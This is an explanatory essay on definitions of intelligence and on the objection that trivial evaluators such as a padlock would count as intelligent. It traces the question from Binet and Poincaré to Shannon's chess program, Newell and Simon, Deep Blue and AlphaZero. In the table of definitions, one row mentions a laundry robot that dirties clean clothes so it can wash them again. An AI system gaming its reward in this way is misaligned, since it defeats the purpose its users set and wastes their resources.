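# Is intelligence the ability to evaluate? Definitions of intelligence and the problem of trivial evaluators

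## What the question asks

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "intelligence" for a general ability to reason, learn and solve problems, but have never agreed on a definition. Some focus on adapting to new circumstances, others on achieving goals, learning quickly or predicting accurately. An older view starts from judgment, the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one or a strong chess move from a weak one. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist behind the first widely used intelligence test, listed judging well among the essential activities of intelligence, according to EBSCO's reference article on the subject.

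The evaluation thesis is the claim that intelligence is the ability to evaluate. An evaluator is anything that takes an option or a situation and returns a verdict, a score or a ranking, so even a thermostat or a garden sieve is one. If intelligence is nothing more than evaluating, then these trivial evaluators are intelligent, which seems absurd. How serious this objection is depends on what "evaluate" means and on how strong a claim the thesis is.

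### A lock with 10,000 codes

A padlock with four wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible codes, and exactly one opens it. The lock is a perfect evaluator of codes because it opens on the right one and stays shut on the other 9,999. But it cannot find the right code itself, because although the code is built into its mechanism, the lock has no way to turn its own wheels.

Something else has to supply the codes. A generator is whatever produces the options that an evaluator judges, and here it could be a hand turning the wheels or a motor that counts up from 0000. Together, the generator and the lock can carry out a search, which means producing options and testing them until one passes or, where there is no pass mark, keeping the best one found. Counting up from 0000 takes about 5,000 tries on average to reach the right code. At one try a second, trying all 10,000 codes takes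 under three hours.

Optimisation means bringing about outcomes that rank high by some standard and would be unlikely by chance. Suppose a thief wants to open combination locks, and a random setting of the wheels has a one in 10,000 chance of opening each lock. A thief who repeatedly opens such locks within forty tries is optimising. The definition does not require thought. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the essayist and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a science-fiction device he once invented, a purely physical effect that narrowed the range of possible outcomes. He describes it as an optimisation process but says it was not intelligence.

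Adaptation is changing one's behaviour in response to experience to do better in new circumstances. A thief adapts if he notices that many owners choose a year of birth as their code and starts the next job by trying codes that begin with 19. The lock doesn't adapt, because after a thousand wrong codes it responds to the next one exactly as it did to the first.

### Testing, ranking and estimating

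The lock evaluates in the narrow sense that it tests an option against a fixed criterion. A second sense of evaluating is ranking options. If the code is 4071, then 4070 has three digits right and 4962 has one, so someone who could see the matches would rank 4070 higher. The lock cannot do this because it rejects both in the same way. A third sense is estimating how well an unfinished situation will turn out. A locksmith who has set two wheels and feels a slight give in the shackle may judge the start promising before there is a complete code to test. Chess players do the same when they assess a position thirty moves from the end. Unlike a working lock's test, such an estimate is a prediction and can be wrong.

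The difference affects how long a search takes. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), calculated the effect in his 1956 paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. If an answer has n components and each can take k values, a searcher who can test only complete answers has kⁿ possibilities to try, while one who can settle each component separately has k × n. For the lock, these numbers are 10,000 and 40. Ashby also gives a lower bound, which a searcher reaches when every reply halves the remaining possibilities. The number of replies then grows only with log₂ N, where N is the number of options. If the lock could answer questions such as "is the code above 4999?", a searcher could find the code with at most 14 of them.

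All three locks open to the same code, but they differ in how much they reveal about wrong codes, and that determines whether a search takes hours or seconds. The gap grows with the size of the problem. Ashby's example has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each. Testing whole combinations is hopeless on any timescale, while finding the right value for one component at a time, at one test a second, takes a little over a day.

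### How much the thesis claims

The strong form of the evaluation thesis holds that evaluating is enough for intelligence, the moderate form that it is the main part, and the weak form that it is only necessary. The lock is a direct counterexample only to the strong form, at least for anyone unwilling to call a padlock intelligent. It also shows that intelligence includes something the lock lacks, but it does not settle whether that part is large or small, so the moderate form could still be true. The lock does not count against the weak form, because evaluation can be necessary for intelligence even if many evaluators are unintelligent, just as fire needs oxygen even though oxygen can be present without fire.

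No well-known author appears to defend the bare claim that intelligence is the ability to evaluate, but Ashby comes closest. In the 1956 paper he begins by observing that any random sequence, if it is long enough, contains all the answers. A child's doodling could produce a correct equation of 13 symbols. Ashby calculates that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read with a suitable code, spell out the same equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The doodling doesn't make the child a mathematician, because the child writes false equations just as readily. With training the child becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby concludes that people admire genius for the wrong thing, since new ideas are easy to produce and the ability to reject most of them is rare.

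Even so, Ashby disclaims any interest in the "real" nature of intelligence; he has problems and wants answers. His design also contains more than an evaluator. It couples a device that vetoes unsatisfactory states to a source of random variation, like a combination lock with a motor turning its wheels. He had built one such machine, the homeostat, which tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until its four needles came to rest at the centre. In the introduction to the reprint, the editor states the thesis more bluntly, saying that generating moves or answers is easy and selecting the right ones is hard, but also qualifies it with the words "to the extent that the essence of intelligence is selection".

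Ashby's later paper *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) describes intelligent processes as goal-seeking processes with a high power of "appropriate selection". It adds that no human or machine can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. The lock meets this condition trivially, because it received its information once, when somebody set the code.

Others have built on Ashby's idea. *Intelligence*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, defines intelligence as the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and then choose well among the things distinguished. It calls the first part creative and notes that Ashby attended mostly to the second. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, argues in *On Intelligence* (2025) that intelligence is knowing when to stop. In his view, any experience resembles countless others in countless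 ways, and an intelligent being settles on the resemblance that matters. This is close to the evaluation thesis, but Downes has in mind recognition shaped by practice, not a separate faculty that makes judgments.

### What a defender can reply

One reply accepts that the lock is intelligent, to a tiny degree, and holds that this seems absurd only if we treat intelligence as all or nothing. It needs a scale on which the lock scores very low. The obvious candidate is Ashby's measure of selection in bits, the number of halvings needed to get from all the options down to one. In his example, a man who decides between the only two plumbers he knows makes a one-bit selection, and the secretary who then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 others makes a selection of 15.6 bits. By the same measure, the lock, which singles out one code in 10,000, scores 13.3 bits, far more than the man. Counting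 the options that an evaluator excludes therefore cannot be the whole measure of intelligence.

The alternative is to add a condition that the lock fails. A defender might require difficulty, so that only hard evaluations count. The difficulty would have to be in reaching the verdict rather than in finding the combination, because a fifth wheel makes the search ten times longer but adds only one comparison to the lock's work. The defender might instead require breadth, since the lock answers only one question about one kind of object. A requirement of efficiency would concern how much is gained from each trial, so it applies more to the thief than to the lock. Or the defender might require learning, which would exclude the lock because its verdicts never improve.

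Any of these excludes the lock, but each is open to an objection. If learning separates the thief from the lock, a critic can ask why intelligence is not simply learning, with evaluation as one of the things a learner gets better at. That would reduce the strong form to the moderate one, or to something weaker.

Rival definitions face trivial cases too. *Does intelligence imply contradiction?* (2008) proposes a formal measure on which an entity's intelligence is the length of its life, counted in steps, minus one. On this measure, a pendulum that swings indefinitely would seem to be highly intelligent. The paper argues that such a score reflects a badly chosen observer, and that judging a pendulum by its regular swing is like judging a chess player by a regular heartbeat. This reply works, but only by letting the observer decide what counts as survival, and a sensible observer already knows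 that pendulums are not intelligent.

### How to judge a definition

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that people arguing about "probability" were often explaining two different notions, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. People who argue about "evaluating" may also be explaining different notions. Carnap called the everyday notion the explicandum and the exact concept that replaces it in science the explicatum. He thought a replacement could be judged only by whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than another, because it made no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

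Carnap proposed four criteria, which the AI researcher Pei Wang quotes on his page *Working Definition*. The new concept should be similar to the old one, usable in most of the cases where people used the old one, though Carnap permits considerable differences. It should be exact, with rules of use clear enough to connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap means useful for stating general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow. For example, zoologists replaced the popular concept of fish, which included whales and seals, with a narrower one that was less similar to it but about which they could say far more.

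Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of Carnap's criteria to definitions of AI, turning exactness into a requirement for a sharp boundary. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses Carnap's original list to look for a definition that permits fair comparison between humans and AI systems. He judges fruitfulness by whether researchers can test for the property and whether the results carry over to the world outside the test. He holds that a definition should have no serious deficiency on any of the four criteria. His verdicts on six candidate definitions follow.

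| Intelligence as | In its favour | Against it | Awkward case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Easy to test; long use in psychology | Leaves out infants and animals; an AI's score may not carry over | A program built only for IQ items |
| Solving complex problems | Simple; close to current AI practice | "Complex" has no exact meaning | A slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze |
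| Maximising reward | Simple; productive in machine learning | Hard to compare rewards between humans and machines | A laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to wash them again |
| Adapting to the environment | Simple; wide support among experts | Far too broad; weak on planning | Bacteria, and viruses with several host species |
| Learning efficiently | Easy to test; rewards good design over sheer data | Assumes unlimited data and computation | Children, who would outrank adults |
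| Predicting accurately | Easy to test; simple | Does not explain why anyone acts on a prediction | A weather-forecasting system |

Nearly every row includes a trivial system, comparable to a lock, that meets the definition. Popular definitions have this problem too. In a survey that Chen cites, 56% of respondents endorsed Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation, more than endorsed any of the eight others offered, but it belongs to the family of definitions that count bacteria as intelligent.

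Of the six definitions, Chen prefers prediction, but he adds the ability to benefit from what one predicts, which he calls gainability. That ability has two parts, proposing actions and assigning a value to the current state. In the lock example, these correspond to a generator and an evaluator. Chen includes the evaluator to rule out trivial cases, because definitions without one may count viruses and plants as intelligent. The lock shows, however, that evaluation has trivial cases too. His comparison is more useful for seeing the drawbacks of each definition than for choosing the best one, since he is judging his own definition against the others. For instance, he defends the exactness of his definition by appealing to its likeness to human prediction, which is a point about similarity.

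Carnap's framework also makes it more plausible to reply that a lock has a tiny degree of intelligence. He distinguished concepts that classify things, concepts that compare them and concepts that measure them, and held that measuring concepts are generally the most fruitful. Ice is not warm, but it has a temperature. A defender of the strong form can hope that intelligence will prove measurable in the same way. The strong form is simple, and it becomes exact once its defender says whether "evaluate" means testing, ranking or estimating. Counting the lock as slightly intelligent makes the concept less similar to the ordinary one, but a sufficient gain in fruitfulness could outweigh that loss, as it did when zoologists stopped classing whales as fish. Such a gain would require a workable scale and laws that connect it with other things. The moderate form is less simple, because its defender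 must also describe the rest of intelligence and weigh it against evaluation. Carnap's criteria do not apply to the weak form, which states a necessary condition and not a definition. The lock does not refute the weak form, because a counterexample would have to be something plainly intelligent that evaluates nothing.

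## Judgment and choice as the core of intelligence, 1905 to 1945

Binet wanted to identify the Paris schoolchildren who needed special teaching, as France was preparing to open separate schools for them. He could not rely on parents, because some would praise their child's abilities to keep the child in an ordinary school, and others would deny those abilities to get free board and lodging. *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) proposed thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty, from which an examiner would give ten or more in at most twenty minutes.

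To choose the tests, Binet had to decide what they were for. He complained that "intelligence" was a vague word that covered nearly everything psychologists study, so he picked out one faculty as fundamental and called it judgment. He also called it good sense, practical sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". Binet treated judging and adapting as the same thing, whereas modern definitions of intelligence as adaptation compete with the evaluation thesis.

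One can exist without the other, as the padlock shows. Binet's tests also have little to do with adaptation in the sense of learning from experience. The examiner must never point out a child's mistakes, so the child has no chance to correct them, and Binet reluctantly dropped a five-minute memorising exercise because it took too long. He seems to have understood adapting to circumstances as responding in a way that fits the situation, which a person can do at the first attempt.

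Binet writes that people who lack judgment may be intellectually deficient, but people who have it never can be. This makes good judgment enough for at least normal intelligence, which is close to the strong form of the evaluation thesis. He then makes the more moderate claim that the other faculties seem of little importance compared with judgment. But his "judgment" already includes initiative, so a lock, which has no initiative, does not have judgment in his sense.

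Binet supports the claim by arguing against two alternatives, the senses and memory. Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman were deaf and blind but very intelligent, so intelligence does not require intact senses. An excellent memory is not enough for intelligence either. Binet measured one girl's memory and found it far better than his own, yet he classed her as an "imbecile", then a clinical term for a marked intellectual disability. These examples do not show that judgment, rather than reasoning or comprehension, makes the difference.

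### Absurd answers and a piece of chocolate

Binet's view of judgment shaped how he marked the answers. The examiner writes a plus for a complete solution, a fraction for a partial one, a minus for none and an exclamation mark for an absurd answer. Binet cared more about absurd answers than ordinary errors because he took them as proof that a child lacked judgment. He designed some questions to invite absurd answers. The examiner asks for the button on a table that has no button, or asks the child to find the "patapoum", a nonsense word, in a picture. The examiner also shows three pairs of unequal lines, then three pairs of equal ones as if nothing had changed. Binet considered it a good sign when a child said "I do not know".

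Even in the memory tests, Binet was also checking whether children could evaluate their own answers. A child who hears 3, 0, 8 and repeats 2, 3, 4, 5 has made a serious error, and Binet thought it worse if the child looked satisfied with the answer.

The first three tests require no judgment of this kind. The child follows a lighted match with its eyes, grasps an object that touches its hand and reaches for one that it sees. In the fourth, the examiner presents half a bar of chocolate and a block of white wood of similar size, and watches whether the child can tell them apart by sight before putting either in its mouth. This is a very simple evaluation, with two options and one criterion, and a cheap sensor could do it. Binet still treated it as part of intelligence, placing it near the bottom of his scale. Further up the scale, children say which of two boxes is heavier, then put five boxes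 in order of weight, and later explain what one should do before making an important decision.

Binet's scale cannot provide the ordering that a defender of the strong form needs, because he ordered its steps by trying them on children. A kitchen scale would fail the first test, since it cannot follow a match, but would beat every child at comparing weights. Binet also denied that his scale measured intelligence in the strict sense, because intellectual qualities cannot be laid against one another as lengths can. It could only rank people. In Carnap's terms, it gave him a comparative concept of intelligence, not a quantitative one.

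Binet also noticed that finding an answer differs from recognising one. He writes that a child asked to point to the coffee mill in a crowded picture must first search for it and then recognise it. In a later test the examiner points and the child supplies the name. People who are exhausted or have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, find naming harder than pointing, because "one recognizes a word more easily than one finds it". This is an early description of a generation-verification gap, the difference between how well someone produces answers and how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Binet was not sure the gap applied to the children he was studying, because those who passed the pointing tests generally passed the naming test too.

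Binet put judgment first in his account of intelligence, but he never tested it alone. His scale also tested production. Children had a minute to find rhymes for *obéissance*, and they had to make up a sentence containing the words Paris, river and fortune, a task he described as a test of invention.

### Poincaré corrects himself

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré also doubted that memory was the key to ability. He could not add without making mistakes, and he expected to be a bad chess player. He thought he would see the danger in a move, reject several others, and then play the first one because he had forgotten the danger. Memory may be distinct from judgment, as Binet held, but a long search needs both.

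In his 1908 Paris lecture *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré asked what a mathematician does when inventing something. The philosopher Paul Souriau had argued in 1881 that the true principle of invention is chance. Jean-Pierre Bertrand, in a chapter of Berranger's collection *Évolutions/Révolutions des valeurs critiques (1860-1940)* (2015), credits Poincaré and the poet Paul Valéry with turning attention to the work that makes an invention possible.

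According to Poincaré, anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but almost all such combinations are worthless. The inventor makes only the few useful ones. He concludes that "invention is discernment, choice". Taken alone, this is the evaluation thesis applied to mathematics, and it anticipates Ashby's view of genius.

A few lines later Poincaré says that "choose" is perhaps not quite the right word, because it suggests a buyer looking through a large number of samples one by one. In mathematics a lifetime would be too short to look through them all. (The possible combinations are infinite in the English translation but finite in the French original, so the obstacle is time.) He says the sterile combinations never come to the inventor's mind, and compares the inventor to a second-round examiner who questions only the candidates who passed the first round.

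The psychologist Zhong and colleagues left out this correction in a 2008 article. In their version, to create "consists of making new combinations of associative elements which are useful", without the other half of Poincaré's sentence, about not making useless ones. *Henri Poincaré*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, reproduces the whole passage alongside an extract from their article.

The omitted half matters because it shifts part of the credit from the evaluator to the generator. If the thief tries only codes that begin with 19, and the padlock's owner used a year of birth, he has 100 codes to try instead of 10,000. This makes the search a hundred times shorter without any improvement in the lock's test. The thief's habit supplies half of the 13.3 bits of selection before he touches the lock, and the lock supplies the other half by rejecting 99 of the remaining 100 codes.

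A defender of the evaluation thesis can answer that the thief did evaluate the other 9,900 codes, by dismissing them all at once. That is a fair description of the thief, who had a reason to dismiss them. But a motor with a fault that stops it from turning the first wheel past 1 also never produces 8,000 of the codes, and nothing has judged those. If every option that fails to appear counts as rejected, then the broken motor evaluates, and it becomes another trivial case for the thesis. So whether evaluation deserves the credit depends on why the bad options are missing.

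Poincaré considered two explanations. One was that the unconscious mind has a delicate intuition of its own and forms only the promising combinations. He said he would hate to accept this, because it would make the unconscious superior to the conscious mind. He preferred the other explanation, that the unconscious forms combinations blindly and a feeling for mathematical beauty lets only the harmonious ones reach consciousness. In support, he observed that when a sudden idea turns out to be false, it would almost always have been elegant if true.

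The second explanation gives the credit back to an evaluator, though a hidden one. But Poincaré saw a problem with it. Even the unconscious could hardly form every possible combination, and a small random sample would probably miss the good one. He proposed that earlier conscious work determines what the unconscious has to work with. He pictured ideas as atoms hooked to a wall. Days of apparently fruitless effort unhook some of them, chosen with the problem in mind, and new combinations form only when they include at least one of these. On this account, the combinations are not generated blindly, because the mathematician has already chosen some of the ideas that go into them.

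Ideas that pass the sieve only seem promising, so the last stage of evaluation is to test them by proof. Poincaré recalls that as he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, the idea came to him, with complete certainty, that the transformations he had used to define a new class of functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He still checked the result when he got home, because such certainty is sometimes mistaken, especially about ideas that come when one is half asleep.

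Poincaré did not think a machine could select among combinations of ideas, because mathematicians feel the rules for choosing and can barely state them. Half a century later, programs that generated candidates and checked them tested this opinion. His evidence came from introspection, which is least useful for studying this selection, since nobody can report on combinations that never reached consciousness. He called his account very hypothetical.

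### Two people to invent anything

In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard built on Poincaré's lecture. He rejected chance as a full explanation of discovery because it could not explain why the biologist Charles Nicolle had discovered the cause of typhus and none of his nurses had. Hadamard thought chance had a part in forming combinations but not in sorting them.

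Hadamard found the same idea in Valéry, whom he quotes from the literary magazine *Nouvelle Revue Française* without giving a date or issue. Valéry says that it takes two to invent anything, one to make up combinations and the other to choose among them and recognise what matters. In his view, what people call genius is much less the work of the first than the readiness of the second to see the value of what the first has produced. Valéry therefore holds the moderate form of the thesis, applied to genius, since he gives the evaluator most of the credit but accepts that invention also needs a generator. Hadamard adds that Saint Augustine had noticed a similar division in Latin, where *cogito*, "I think", comes from shaking together and *intelligo*, "I understand", from selecting among.

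Hadamard was delighted that Poincaré and Valéry agreed, but they agree much more on Poincaré's first statement than on his correction. Valéry's chooser has a mass of material to look over, like the buyer with the samples. Hadamard deals with the difference by putting both the making and the choosing in the unconscious. He says the mind must construct a very large number of possible combinations to find the few fruitful ones, and it discards the useless ones before we notice them.

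Most of his argument depends on that assumption. If the mind constructs the bad combinations, something has to reject them, and Valéry's chooser deserves the credit. If preparation keeps most of them from forming, as Poincaré's comparison with atoms suggests, much of the skill lies in what the first partner offers. Hadamard could not observe which happens. He also criticised the surveys of mathematicians' working habits made early in the century, because they covered how people had succeeded but never why they had failed. Reports of failure might have shown whether unsuccessful mathematicians lacked good ideas or had them and passed them over.

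### Adaptation, and what the tests test

By the time Hadamard wrote, psychologists had been arguing about definitions for decades. Binet's tests had spread to the United States, and in 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published leading researchers' answers to the question of what intelligence is. The answers differed widely. Rudolf Pintner defined intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations in life, and Stephen Colvin also wrote of learning to adjust to one's environment. Binet had offered adaptation as another name for judgment, but it was now a separate definition.

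Some definitions of intelligence still involved judgment. Edward Thorndike defined intelligence as the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact. This definition includes a standard for evaluating responses, but someone else can apply it, and the person who responds well need not be able to say why the response is good. L. L. Thurstone came closer to Poincaré by describing an intelligent person as one who can hold back an instinctive reaction and revise it by trial and error in imagination before acting, which requires both a generator and an evaluator.

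Two years later the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring proposed a way around the disagreement, writing in the *New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow starting point, to be widened as evidence came in. The definition lets researchers keep measuring without first settling what judgment is, but it gives them no reason to prefer one test to another. A test consisting only of memory exercises would have ranked Binet's girl near the top, and on Boring's definition alone nobody could object that it had failed to measure her intelligence.

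Binet had chosen his questions with an idea of intelligence already in mind, and marking the answers took judgment too. An examiner asked one child what one should do when one needs good advice, and the child replied, "one says nothing". Binet thought the answer might have had a curious meaning if an adult had intended it ironically, but he gave the schoolchild no credit for it.

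## Evaluation and search in the first AI programs, from 1950

Poincaré doubted that a machine could select well among combinations of ideas. Chess let computer scientists test part of that doubt, because the rules determine the possible moves and the program only has to choose among them. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained how a general-purpose computer could play a tolerably good game. He picked chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined and because people generally believe playing it well takes thought. A machine that played well would force them either to accept that a machine can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

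A typical position has about thirty legal moves, which are easy to list. Shannon describes a routine for each kind of piece. The bishop's routine steps outwards along each diagonal until it reaches another piece or the edge. A controlling routine then discards any move that leaves the king in check. Together these routines form a generator, and a computer with nothing else can play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and usually checkmated it in four or five moves. He put the chance of random play beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then world champion, at about one in 10⁷⁵.

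### Shannon's formula

To choose among the moves, Shannon added an evaluator. It gives each position P a number f(P), which is positive when White stands better and negative when Black does:

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

Each lowercase letter stands for White's total minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p are for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letter w is for doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weaknesses, and m is for mobility, the number of legal moves available. The king's weight of 200 is larger than the other terms can total, so no gain of material can make up for losing the king. Shannon described the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates. The dots stand for further terms, such as king safety.

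Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and an extra pawn. The material score is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. If Black has one isolated pawn and White has none, White gains 0.5. If White also has five more legal moves than Black, it gains another 0.5, for a total of +2.

This is evaluation in the sense of estimating. Shannon took most of the terms from chess players' maxims, which he regarded as generalisations from many games that have exceptions. Computing the score takes only counting and adding, so the formula by itself is hardly more intelligent than a kitchen scale.

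### Minimax

The simplest way to use the formula is to try each legal move, score the resulting position and play the move with the highest score. Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. Ignoring the small terms, the capture scores +1 and a quiet move scores 0, so the program takes the pawn. Black then takes the queen, and the score falls by nine to −8.

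Minimax avoids this blunder by taking the opponent's reply into account. With one move for each side, it has five steps:

1. List White's legal moves.
2. For each of them, list Black's legal replies.
3. Score every position that results.
4. Give each White move the lowest score among its replies, on the assumption that Black will choose that reply.
5. Play the White move whose lowest score is the highest.

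The queen's capture now gets −8. The quiet move gets 0, provided that no reply wins anything for Black, so the program plays it. In symbols, if Mᵢ is a move by White and Mᵢⱼ is a reply by Black, White chooses i to maximise the minimum over j of f(MᵢⱼMᵢP). To look further ahead, the program works backwards from the last positions to the present one, taking the maximum at White's moves and the minimum at Black's.

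A program that always stops searching at a fixed point repeats the blunder at the end of the search. If the last move it examines is a queen taking a defended pawn, it counts the pawn and misses the recapture. Shannon's example is an exchange of queens, in which White is a queen ahead for one move. He concluded that the formula works only in quiet positions, so he wrote a second function to evaluate whether a position is quiet. The function treats a position as not quiet if a king is in check, if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, or if a piece has more attackers than defenders. The program keeps searching until it reaches a quiet position, up to a limit of about ten moves.

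The larger difficulty is time. A move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. At a million evaluations a second, the program would need more than 16 minutes for each move. Human players consider far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud about a position, and in one experiment the master considered 44 positions. Shannon proposed a third function, which would rate moves before the program explored them, with high values for checks, captures and attacks. This puts some of the selection into the generator, where Poincaré had put it in his correction.

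None of these functions improves with experience. Shannon thought the machine's main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, but he considered the methods available at the time for making it learn impractical.

### Trading evaluation for search

How far ahead a program has to look depends on how good its evaluator is. A perfect evaluator would return +1 if White can force a win, 0 if the game is a draw with best play and −1 if Black can force a win. A program with this evaluator would only need to look one move ahead. If White can force a win, at least one legal move leads to another position scored +1, and White can find it by scoring the position after each move. Black's reply cannot change that value, because a forced win works against every reply, so White will again have a move to a +1 position next turn. The game must eventually end, because it is drawn after fifty moves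 without a capture or a pawn move, and Shannon includes the count of those moves in his definition of a position. White therefore wins by always moving to a position scored +1.

Some games have such an evaluator. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last match wins. A player can evaluate a position by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If all the counts are even, the player about to move is losing. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single one, so the player about to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of three leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even count in every column. Westinghouse exhibited a machine at the New York World's Fair that played Nim perfectly without needing to look more than one move ahead.

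At the other extreme, a program could follow every line of play to the end of the game. Its evaluator would then only have to recognise a win, a draw or a loss, which a beginner can do. Minimax would work back from these results to find a perfect move in the current position. Shannon calculated that this would involve about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, and that a machine examining one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

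Real programs fall between these extremes. Each further move by both sides makes an exhaustive search take about a thousand times as long. A better evaluator is therefore worth having if it lets a program search one move less deeply and still choose equally well, even if each evaluation takes several hundred times as long.

This makes it hard to tell whether good play comes from the evaluator or the search. The program that searches to the end plays perfectly with a trivial evaluator. A defender of the evaluation thesis can correctly reply that the search is itself a way of evaluating, since it finds the true value of the present position. But this reply makes the thesis much less informative, because such an evaluator works by generating moves and replies, and evaluation is then no longer separate from generation and search.

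Both extremes also assume that somebody can list the options. This is easy in chess, but Poincaré's mathematician has no such list. Suppose a writer wants to produce a good text of 100 characters, using 26 letters and the space. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts, more than all of Shannon's lines of play, so a perfect judge of finished texts would be almost no help in finding a good one. If the judge could also tell whether a beginning can still lead to a good text, Ashby's k × n would apply, and the writer would need at most 27 × 100 = 2,700 judgments. A perfect evaluator can replace search only if it can also judge unfinished work and the possible next steps fit on a short list.

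### Problems as a generator and a test

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University wrote some of the earliest AI programs and received the 1975 Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. In their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they treat chess as one case of a general pattern. They say that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test.

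They use this to answer a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for something unknown and recognise it once found. They argue that the test lets us recognise it, and that we can have a test without knowing how to construct something that passes it. Every chess player can recognise checkmate, but no player or program has a generator that produces only winning moves.

The equation 7x + 3 = 4x + 18 illustrates where they think intelligence comes in. The test substitutes a number for x and checks whether the two sides are equal. A crude generator could count up from 0 and reach the answer, 5, on the sixth try. A better one subtracts 4x from both sides, subtracts 3 and divides by 3. If we replace 18 with 1,803, the answer becomes 600 and counting takes 601 tries, but the algebra still takes three steps. The better generator produces only equations with the same solution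 as the original, so part of the test is built into it.

Newell and Simon conclude that intelligence shows in how much search a system avoids by using what it knows about the problem, not in how much search it does. Their example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board exactly. Someone could try every arrangement, but it is quicker to notice that the missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work.

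A system can avoid search only if the solutions follow some pattern. If they are scattered at random, no system can do better than any other except by luck. Intelligence helps the thief with the padlock only if the owner chose a code that follows a pattern, such as a year of birth.

This account gives a simple answer to the objection about the lock. The test is part of the problem, and the solver is whoever has to find something that passes it. A lock is part of the thief's problem, just as the rule of checkmate is part of the chess player's, so there is no more reason to call the lock intelligent than to call the equation intelligent. The account also counts against the strong form of the evaluation thesis, because it implies that someone with a perfect test has all the intelligent work left to do.

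But it does not remove evaluation from the solver. Newell and Simon say that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next", and choosing wisely means comparing the options. Best-first search, one of the standard methods they describe, continues from whichever partial solution seems closest to the goal, so the program has to estimate that distance. Their account therefore separates two of the senses of "evaluate". The test of a finished answer is part of the problem, and the solver estimates how promising an unfinished one is. Shannon's formula is an evaluator of the second kind, because it is useful only for choosing a move and does not contain the rules of chess.

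Newell and Simon deny that there is any single "intelligence principle", so for them neither half of this division is the whole of intelligence. They also leave open how a solver finds a useful way to represent a problem, as when someone first thinks of colouring the squares. And they start from problems that already have a test. When nobody has settled what would count as a solution, deciding that may take more judgment than the rest of the work.

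### Chess programs from Deep Blue to play without search

In the same lecture, Newell and Simon said that brute-force search had come to look much less promising as a way to play good chess. They pointed out that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches and seem to rely on recognising some 50,000 patterns. Twenty-one years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. According to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine's longer searches averaged 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. In that time it could follow every line of play for about twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines further.

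Deep Blue also had a far more detailed evaluator than Shannon's, with over 8,000 features. An earlier version with about 6,400 had lost to Kasparov in 1996. Before the rematch, Campbell and colleagues decided that the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluator. This suggests that the earlier machine lacked a good enough evaluator, but they also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so the evaluator was not the only difference between the two versions.

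AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, shifted the balance from search towards evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how a neural network replaced the handmade formula. Given a position, the network returns a value, which estimates the game's result, and a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move. The program uses both to decide which lines to search. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random play. After each game, training moved the network's values closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the choices the search had made, which improved later searches.

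AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the network, which concentrated the search on the most promising lines. Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many positions, but AlphaZero's saving in computation was smaller than that, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes much more computation than adding up Stockfish's features.

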